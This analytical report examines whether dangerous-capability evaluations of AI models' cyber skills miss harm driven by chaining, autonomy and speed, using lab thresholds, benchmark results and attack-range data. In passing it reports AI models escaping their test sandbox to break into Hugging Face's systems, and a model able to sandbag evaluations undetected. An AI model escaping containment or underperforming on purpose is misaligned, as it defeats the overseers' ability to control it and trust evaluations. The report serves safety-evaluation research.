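# Why tests of an AI model's peak skill may miss harm caused by integration and speed

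## What dangerous capability evaluations are and what they are used for

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for managing such risks, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

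Evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance to learn the most it can do, a practice called elicitation. They may remove the safeguards that normally make the model refuse, connect it to hacking tools and allow it plenty of computing time. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists the main ways to test a model's skill at computer attacks. In a capture-the-flag task, the model faces a self-contained hacking puzzle with a checkable answer. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the model can safely attempt a whole attack. Question sets test the model's knowledge, and security experts also probe models by hand. In a controlled trial, one group of people works with the model and another with ordinary aids such as a search engine, and the difference in their performance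 is the model's uplift.

Developers run these tests on their own models, often before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more close to release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and outside organisations such as METR, a research nonprofit, also test models. How much outsiders can learn depends on what the developer lets them use. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, outside evaluators get the company's most capable model versions, with minimal safeguards and visible written reasoning. The template also has the developer run lighter tests during training, for instance at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for gains in efficiency).

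Toby Shevlane and colleagues set out the idea of dangerous capability evaluations in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They separated whether a model could cause extreme harm from whether it would be inclined to, and they wanted the answers to inform decisions about training, release and security. In the same year, METR proposed that developers commit in writing to link test results to safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, piloted the first such policy that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these documents.

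### The stages of a computer attack

The companies' cyber thresholds use terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or method that uses it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix exists at the time of the attack. Most flaws are already public, but attackers can still use them against systems whose owners have not installed the fix. A "hardened" target is one whose owner has installed the fixes and added further protections, such as a second proof of identity at login.

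A single exploit seldom gets an attacker to their goal. Attackers usually begin by gathering information about the target (reconnaissance). They then need a foothold on one machine, perhaps through a deceptive email, a stolen password or an unpatched flaw. Next, they try to gain wider permissions on that machine (privilege escalation) and to reach others on the same network (lateral movement). The last step is to copy the data, lock the files for ransom or disrupt the service. Security specialists call this sequence a kill chain. Each stage uses what the earlier ones produced, so a failure at any stage can end the attack.

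MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, sorts the behaviour of real attackers into tactics (the aim of each step) and techniques (how the attacker achieves it). Investigators can use these shared categories to compare cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses them to classify a year of Anthropic's investigations into people who misused AI for attacks. Developers can use the same kind of catalogue in advance to look for the bottleneck step, which is the one that most limits who can carry out an attack or how often. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this step may occur at any stage of an attack.

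A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software repeatedly carries out the actions it proposes, returns the results and lets it choose what to do next. The code and tools that make this possible are called the scaffold. The same model can achieve much more with a better scaffold, so a test score describes the model and scaffold together. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore commits the company to seek suitable scaffolding and computing time so that its tests also cover the systems other people are likely to build with the model.

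### The cyber thresholds

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer must add safeguards. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, called High and Critical. A model reaches High when it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. Critical is the level at which OpenAI sees a qualitatively new threat. The definitions date from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying them in September 2026. Each definition has two clauses, and a model reaches the level if it meets either one.

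| OpenAI level | Finding and exploiting flaws | Running a whole operation |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | The model automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" |
| Critical | With tools, the model can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened, critical real-world systems, with no person stepping in | Given only a broad goal, the model can work out "novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish |

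Whole operations therefore appear at both levels. High and Critical differ mainly in the novelty of the operation and the strength of the target. OpenAI bases High on the danger of "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", and Critical on the danger of novel operations, which it considers the most serious because they are "unpredictable and scarce". An AI that ran familiar attacks in enormous numbers would meet the definition of High, but on this wording it would not reach Critical however many it ran.

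The same framework has a separate entry for "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI lists it as a research category because it does not yet meet the criteria for full tracking. One criterion is that the harm must be new, and a harm can count as new if nobody could previously cause it at that scale or cost.

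Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This definition describes consequences and doesn't specify a hard task or an operation, so the company has to decide which test results would be evidence that a model has reached the threshold.

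Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated July 2026, has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still listed an Anthropic entry on "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples included both novel chains of zero-day exploits and "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". Anthropic now covers cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, which it published under a California law and which also sorts capabilities into tiers. A commentary on its latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), identifies offensive cyber as the largest single cause of changes in that document.

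Other AI companies use a similar mix of thresholds. According to the Forum, nearly every member company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker, and most also have a threshold for attacks that run from start to finish with little or no human help. Meta had one threshold of each kind, plus a third for widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, where the concern is volume.

### How a result leads to safeguards or a delay

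Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Test results can change a company's plans before any model reaches a risk threshold. Late in 2025, OpenAI disclosed that its models' score on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and said it was planning as though each new model could reach its "High" capability level in cybersecurity (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). It released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity the following February.

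The first Critical rating came in September 2026, for a model called Astra. OpenAI had already announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that its largest planned training run was on hold and that it had suspended some other training for two weeks. The company was responding both to the evaluation and to a separate incident in which OpenAI models undergoing cyber tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

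OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then the company had delayed the model's release and parts of its development, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. OpenAI's written rule is to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified sufficient safeguards, but in practice it stopped some work and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. The results it published that day came from exploit benchmarks and from expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. All of them concern the clause about zero-days. Meeting one clause is enough for the rating, so OpenAI did not have to show that Astra could also run a novel operation from beginning to end.

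Google DeepMind's procedure sets an "alert threshold" below the capability threshold. "Early warning evaluations" show how close a model is to the capability threshold, and the alert threshold is meant to flag that the model may cross it before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company must analyse the risk and prepare a response. A model that has crossed the capability threshold can be released to outside users only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

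Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches none of its thresholds an acceptable risk for further development and release, because it expects such a model to lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the safeguards that depend on them may never be applied.

### The claim in four premises

The worry about what the tests overlook can be set out as an argument.

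1. Dangerous capability evaluations mostly measure a model's skill ceiling, the hardest task it can complete under favourable test conditions.
2. Much real harm requires no task of that difficulty.
3. What has changed in recent harm is chaining (the completion of dependent steps, each using the results of earlier ones), autonomy (the share of decisions and actions that the AI takes without a person) and speed.
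4. Chaining, autonomy and speed can vary independently of the skill ceiling.

Conclusion: dangerous capability evaluations may miss harm.

The tests that evaluators run may differ from the thresholds they are meant to check. A company can include "end-to-end" in its definition of a threshold and still use hard puzzles to decide whether a model has reached it. Some evaluations, however, use cyber ranges, where a model attempts a whole attack.

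The second premise depends on what counts as "harm". An attack with a stolen password can seriously harm its victim and still fall far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone can therefore accept that ordinary crime needs only ordinary skill and still think the evaluations test for the right things, because their purpose is to catch catastrophic risks. But small attacks may add up. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether companies should count the help a model gives to many novices, who together might overwhelm defenders, or only the help it gives to a single actor attempting a very large attack.

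The third premise is historical and does not follow from the second, because criminals succeeded without rare skills long before they had AI. It needs evidence that recent attacks differ from older ones in how far an AI linked the steps, how little human direction it needed and how fast the operation went. Some people close to the evidence already describe the change in similar terms. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* begins its case for stronger defences with AI's effect on the "speed, scale, and economics" of cybersecurity, and Guru and colleagues question whether an attacker's technical sophistication is a good guide to the risk they pose.

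The argument depends mostly on integration and speed being independent of peak skill. If models that solve harder puzzles also become faster and better at long operations by a predictable amount, evaluators lose little by using puzzle scores as a proxy for both. The argument therefore needs cases in which peak skill doesn't predict the other two, such as a model with modest peak skill that completes whole operations, or a model whose results change greatly with its scaffold while the hardest puzzle it can solve stays the same.

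Even if this conclusion is right, rare skills may also be dangerous, and peak-skill tests may still be worth running. The following sections check the premises against recorded attacks and test results.

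## Peak difficulty: what a test of the hardest solvable task shows

A model's skill ceiling is the hardest task it can complete under favourable test conditions. To measure it, an evaluator has to choose a set of tasks ranked by difficulty, a scaffold, a compute limit for each attempt, and a number of attempts. The measured ceiling is the highest-ranked task the model completes at least once. Changing any of these choices can change the result, even if the model stays the same.

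Other measurements of the same model can give quite different results. Reliability is the chance that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. Average performance is the mean of that chance over all the tasks in a test, including the easy ones. Uplift depends on the user as well as the model. A model that solves a very hard puzzle in one attempt out of twenty has high peak skill but low reliability, and it may give no uplift on that puzzle to an expert who could already solve it.

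### Grading tasks by difficulty

Evaluators usually rank tasks by how hard they expect people to find them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes some of its tasks as apprentice-level and others as needing ten years of experience. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, sorts the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber suite into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. These challenges use real software and devices with no planted flaws.

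Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved an Elite challenge. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on either. Some of these differences may be chance, but they suggest that a task's expected difficulty is only a rough guide to how hard a model will find it, and that the "hardest task solved" therefore depends partly on who ranked the tasks.

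A test can also become too easy to find a model's limit. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag set and another older benchmark because its models now solve nearly everything in them, which evaluators call saturation. A saturated test shows only that a model's peak skill is at least enough to solve the hardest task in the test.

### Counting the best of several attempts

Many tests give the model several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt works. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

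1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Someone who sees only the 65% could easily think the model can usually do the task, though it fails nine times out of ten.

The formula applies to a single task and can mislead when applied to a benchmark's average score. SRE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol solves 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had the same 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. Sol must have failed some tasks almost every time while solving others easily. Astra's score rose from 88.0% in one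 attempt to 99.2% within four. With retries, Astra solved more than nine-tenths of the tasks it had failed at first, while Sol solved less than a third of those it had failed.

Whether to count the best attempt depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can try again unobserved and pays only for the extra computing. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and the attacker may not get another. In Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage attack scenarios, Astra succeeded at least once in nine scenarios but in only 59% of attempts on average. The average is the better guide to how the model would do in an attack that allows one try.

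### ExploitBench and the version with recent flaws

Exploit benchmarks give a model a known flaw and ask it to write a working exploit. ExploitBench uses 41 past flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the code that fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, explains the scoring. A grading program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the flawed code to "arbitrary code execution" (running whatever code the attacker chooses). The model has five attempts at each flaw and earns full credit if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution.

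ExploitGym is larger and stricter. It has 869 challenges, drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and it gives no credit for partial progress. A second AI checks that the model exploited the intended flaw. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the challenges and Sol on 30.3%.

On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected this was partly due to contamination, meaning the model had seen the answers, or something close to them, in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different old flaw and used it to run its own code.

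OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

Contamination probably explains some of Astra's drop from 100% to 39%, but the two versions of the test also differ in other ways. OpenAI cautions that some of the recent flaws may not allow arbitrary code execution under the test's conditions, so a perfect score may be impossible. The new version includes attacks on official releases of Chrome, whereas the original tests V8 outside a full browser. The scoring probably differs too. The original uses the best of five attempts. The newer score must average over repeated attempts or give partial credit, because a count of solved tasks out of 20 can't come to exactly 39%.

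The test's limits also affected Sol's score. The benchmark stopped each attempt after 300 turns, and Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times Sol's benchmark score and about three times 11.5%. The newer test required only exploits of known flaws, but Astra also found and used two zero-days. Its lower score therefore came with evidence of a rarer skill than the one ExploitBench is designed to measure.

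### Time horizons

Puzzle scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, since each has its own scale. A time horizon puts tasks on a common scale by using the time that a human expert needs for them. Evaluators record how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths and then fit a curve to the results. A common choice is the logistic curve:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

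The variable t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β), so with β = 1 the odds fall to about 37% of what they were.

The same formula gives the horizon for any other success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so β(log2 h − log2 t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore h × 2^(−1.39/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of one hour, the results are as follows.

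| Steepness β | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 1 | 23 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 2 | 37 minutes | 12 minutes |

The 80% horizon is much shorter unless the curve is very steep. The 99% horizon, which matters if one failure would ruin an operation, is shorter still and depends heavily on β. It is also hard to measure, because an evaluator needs hundreds of attempts to tell a 99% success rate from a 97% one.

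AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to self-contained hacking tasks and reports 80% horizons. For example, it found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon would grow nearly threefold a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Leaving out any single model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's data on software engineering give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

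Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then scored well above the trend, and the test could no longer measure them properly. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. When nearly every attempt succeeds, the data don't show where success would begin to fall, so the upper end of the estimated horizon is very uncertain.

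#### Do time horizons already measure whole operations?

A critic of the wider argument could reply that time horizons already measure what puzzle scores miss. Long tasks usually have many steps, so a model with a long horizon must be able to keep working and recover from mistakes without human help. AISI uses time horizons to measure autonomy. On this view, the gap between peak skill and the ability to complete whole operations has mostly closed.

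The objection is partly right, because a time horizon is better evidence of autonomy than a score on short puzzles. But the time a human needs for a task reflects both its difficulty and its length. An expert might spend eight hours on a single flaw that needs one clever idea, or eight hours checking two hundred machines for a missing update. Both count as eight-hour tasks, though the first mainly tests insight and the second mainly tests persistence. Two models with the same horizon could therefore differ in which of these tasks they can do.

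The result also depends on which tasks are included. AISI bases its horizons on self-contained problems and leaves out its cyber ranges, of which it had only two at the time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in only three of ten attempts. The horizon also measures how long a person would need, not how long the model takes. A model that finishes an eight-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that needs two days, although a defender would have far less time to respond to the first.

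### How the ceiling depends on spending

AISI stops each attempt in its horizon tests after 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The limit lets AISI compare old and new models, but it also makes the new ones look less capable than they are. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

AISI and Irregular studied the effect of such limits directly. Each tested models from before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both also let the model condense its earlier work so that it could continue after its working memory filled up.

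According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while older models gained less from the extra tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

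Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling.

Even at the 50-million-token limit, a single attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. The cost of a full evaluation comes from repeating many tasks many times. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything. It falls as successes become more common, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

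The finding covers only hacking tasks, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software engineering. AISI and Irregular also couldn't separate exactly how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the scaffold. For hacking, though, a stated ceiling means little unless the test budget is also reported. A developer that tests with a small budget may place a model below a threshold that a patient attacker could reach with a few hundred dollars.

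### Sorting the tests in a safety report

The wider argument starts from the premise that dangerous capability evaluations mostly measure peak skill. OpenAI's system card for Astra is a good place to check this, because OpenAI used these tests to decide that a model had reached its highest cyber threshold. In the table, a "peak skill" test requires the model to solve a self-contained technical problem, such as finding or exploiting a flaw, while a "whole operation" test requires it to take an attack through several dependent stages towards a goal. Sol's results are in brackets where available.

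| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws | 100% (78.5%) | Peak skill |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 recent V8 flaws | 39.0% (5.5%) | Peak skill |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in varied software | 42.4% (30.3%) | Peak skill |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | 85.4% (79.1%) | Peak skill |
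| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without source code | 99.2% within four attempts (68.7%) | Peak skill |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit components like those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 (1 of 22) | Peak skill |
| Browser assessment | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser | Working exploit chain | Peak skill |
| Operating system assessment | The same for a hardened operating system | Working exploit | Peak skill |
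| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and devices | 86 of 226 (34 of 226) | Peak skill |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out multi-stage attacks | 59% of attempts (27%) | Whole operation |
| Atomic Challenges | Complete narrow tasks in exploitation, network attack and evading detection | 20 of 22 at least once | Other |

Nine of the eleven tests measure peak skill and one measures whole operations. The browser and operating system assessments are the hardest to classify. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, but were not allowed to offer it ideas. Astra's first successful browser exploit took 29 hours and ran against a version without some of the standard protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt it to the official release. Both tasks were long and autonomous, but the browser task ended when Astra's code ran outside the browser's protections,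 and the other ended when Astra gained full control of the operating system. Astra did not have to choose a victim, move through a network or steal anything. Even if both count as whole operations, the total is only three out of eleven.

The tests are narrower than OpenAI's own description of the danger. The same system card says that the company assesses risk "at the operation and campaign level", considering whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, write exploits, chain steps together and sustain an intrusion. Most of the tests deal with finding flaws and writing exploits. The card also has some evidence on cost. OpenAI reports how many tokens Astra used, and Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol.

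Other recent documents have a similar emphasis. Anthropic's September 2026 summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 names four cyber evaluations as examples, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and all four concern finding or exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's newer *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed its Critical assessment from "additional informational" ones, so a test can appear in a safety report without counting towards the threshold decision.

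Government testing is more mixed. AISI has used cyber ranges alongside its narrow tasks, and in December 2026 it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The premise therefore fits the developers' reports better than the field as a whole. The word "ceiling" also needs qualifying, because several of the tests in the table report an average success rate on hard tasks, not the hardest task the model can solve.

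### What low and high scores can show

If a kind of harm requires a skill that a model lacks even under favourable conditions, the model can't cause that harm by itself. Early tests that let a developer rule out a danger rely on this reasoning. OpenAI could no longer use it in August, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra.

The conclusion from such a test depends on the number of tasks and on the budget and tools the model is given. Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's seven Elite challenges, but seven is a small sample. Even if Astra could solve 35% of all challenges of that kind, there would be about a 5% chance that a random seven would include none it could solve. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts saw Astra break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two groups used different targets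 and may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". OpenAI also gave the model web access and days of work by many agents, whereas Irregular's test environments had no public internet access. Irregular's results alone would have understated how dangerous Astra was.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In adversarial tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This is not evidence that Astra held back in the cyber evaluations, but a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill if the evaluator can't be sure the model was trying.

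Even an accurate low score applies only to attacks that need the tested skill. A model that cannot write exploits might still be able to carry out an attack that begins with a stolen password.

High scores on narrow tasks don't establish that a model can combine those tasks. In Irregular's Atomic Challenges, Sol averaged 94% on network attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, but it succeeded in only 27% of its attempts at multi-stage scenarios. Astra averaged 100% on both kinds of narrow task and 59% on the scenarios. The scenarios may contain harder steps, so the difficulty of linking steps may not explain the whole gap. Still, an evaluator who saw only the narrow scores would have overestimated how well both models would do on the scenarios.

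The same results also give some support to the view that peak skill is a fair proxy for other abilities, since Astra beat Sol on both the hardest individual problems and the multi-stage scenarios. But with only two models, both from the same company, this is weak evidence of how closely the two abilities rise together.

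## Chaining, autonomy and integration: completing long operations

Irregular's multi-stage scenarios require several abilities at once, so a low score doesn't show which one a model lacks. The model may fail at chaining (it loses track of the steps), autonomy (it needs a person to decide what comes next) or integration (it has no way to act on the systems it is meant to attack). Each of these failures can occur without the others.

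Chaining requires only that each step build on earlier ones, as in a company's nightly backup program. The program copies a database, compresses the copy, encrypts it and sends it to another building. If one step fails, the later ones have nothing to work on. But the program's author made every decision in advance, so if someone renames the database, the program stops.

Autonomy is the AI's share of the decisions and actions, and it can be high even when the AI doesn't chain steps together. An AI mail filter that judges every incoming message and blocks the suspicious ones is highly autonomous, but it handles each message in a single, separate step. The size of the share depends on what is counted, so a percentage for autonomy means little unless its author explains the count. Suppose a person picks a target, approves two turning points and decides when to stop, while an AI runs 4,000 commands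 in between. The AI has taken 99.9% of the actions but may have made none of the most important decisions.

Integration means joining a model to tools, data, accounts and people so that the whole system can carry out an operation. For example, an office assistant built on a modest model might have access to a firm's email, customer records and bank account. It can't write an exploit, and it may need an employee's approval for every action, so its autonomy is low. It could still send the firm's money to a fraudster if a careless employee clicked "approve", whereas a much more skilful model in a chat window couldn't, because it has no access to the account. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can both write an attack script and run it, so a novice no longer has to work out how to use what the model wrote.

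Integration makes it possible to direct models and tools through the stages of an operation, which is called orchestration. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a model moving through a network during an attack has to remember which passwords open which machines, decide whether to explore one machine further or move on to the next, and consider how each action might alert the defenders. Irregular distinguishes tests of a single task, of one path through an attack, and of a whole campaign with several possible routes. It reports that models commonly do well at separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or repair problems that their own actions caused.

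### The arithmetic of 32 steps

AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. Suppose a model gets one try at each step and a single failure ends the attack. If the chance of success at each step is p, the chance of completing all 32 is p^32.

A model that succeeds 95% of the time at each step has a 19% chance of finishing the attack. At 99% per step, the chance is 72%. An improvement of four percentage points on each step, which might look minor on a test of single tasks, makes the attack almost four times as likely to succeed.

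Retries make an even larger difference. If the model can retry each step twice, it fails a step only when all three tries go wrong. At a 95% success rate per try, the chance of that is 0.05^3, or about one in 8,000, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises above 99%.

But retrying other steps, or doing them reliably, can't make up for one hard step that the model has a single chance to get right. If the model succeeds at that step 10% of the time, the whole attack can succeed at most 10% of the time.

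| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 95%, one try | 19% |
| 99%, one try | 72% |
| 95%, with up to two retries | 99.6% |
| 99% at 31 steps and 10% at one, one try each | 7% |

The last row supports testing peak skill. When every route to the goal passes through one very difficult step, a model's ability at that step largely determines whether the attack works. This holds only if the step is unavoidable, and an attacker doesn't need an exploit when a stolen password would work.

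The third row is a reason to test recovery from errors. In an extreme case, a model that succeeds at each step only half the time has less than one chance in four billion of completing 32 steps without a failure. If it can retry each failed step without limit, it will eventually finish, after an average of 64 attempts. On a network where failed attempts have no consequences, this model would complete the operation more often than one that succeeds 95% of the time but stops after its first mistake.

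### Why the steps are not independent

A model's chance of completing an operation is the product of its chances of completing each step after it has completed all the earlier ones. Evaluators seldom know those probabilities. If they use success rates from separate tasks instead, they assume that a step is equally hard in isolation and in the middle of an operation.

Irregular's results for Sol and Astra show that multiplying success rates on separate tasks can be a misleading way to estimate success on a long operation. Sol had an 85% success rate on separate exploitation tasks. At that rate, the chance of completing eight independent steps would be 27%, which happens to be Sol's score on the multi-stage scenarios. By the same calculation, Astra would never fail a scenario, because it had a perfect score on the separate tasks, but it failed in 41% of its attempts.

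Mistakes can make later steps harder. A model that records the wrong location for a password file may base an hour of work on the error. In a long operation, the model also has to condense its notes to fit its working memory, and may drop a detail it needs later. Failures of this kind that Irregular tracks include "context drift" and actions that don't match the actual state of the network.

Success at one step can also make later steps easier. An administrator's password may open many machines, and a model that understands the network's layout early on may do well from then on. Successes then cluster in certain runs. If a model failed at every step in one run out of twenty and at none in the other nineteen, it would have a 95% success rate both at each step and for the whole operation, far above the 19% expected if the steps were independent.

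The calculation for retries has a similar weakness, because it assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. That is reasonable if the model made a typing error but not if it lacks necessary knowledge. Suppose that, at each step, there is a 1% chance that the model can't succeed however often it tries. Retries then can't raise its success rate above 99% per step, and its chance of completing the operation falls from over 99% back to about 72%.

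To recover from an error, a model has to notice it, find the cause and try something different, with enough of its budget left to do so. AISI found that, until late 2025, most models struggled to keep track of where they were and to recover from failures, so a larger budget mostly increased the cost. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models available by the end of January 2026. On capture-the-flag tasks, the models tended to succeed at the first try or not at all, and they rarely corrected a failed approach. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's finding that the newest models used large budgets well, because the two groups used different tasks and set-ups, and many of the 13 models were well behind the best of the time.

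### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's ranges measure how far models get through an attack when they have to make all the decisions themselves. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and tries to gain control of all of it. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which operates machinery in a plant. AISI placed weaknesses in both ranges so that a route exists from the first step to the last. Neither range has defenders or penalizes the model for setting off alarms.

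AISI's agent has a simple scaffold. The model learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signals about partial progress (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased completed steps by up to 59%. As on AISI's narrow tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same amount. For Opus 4.6, this was nearly two steps, which brought its average to about 16 at 100 million tokens. An attacker can get this benefit without technical knowledge by paying for the model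 to keep working.

The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack and about six hours for the part the model completed. The other ten steps would therefore take the expert about eight hours, or 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes each for the first 22. Measured in expert time, more than half of the work remained after the model had completed two-thirds of the steps. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, but a real operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

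The seven models made much less progress on Cooling Tower. The most recent ones completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and none got past three.

#### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

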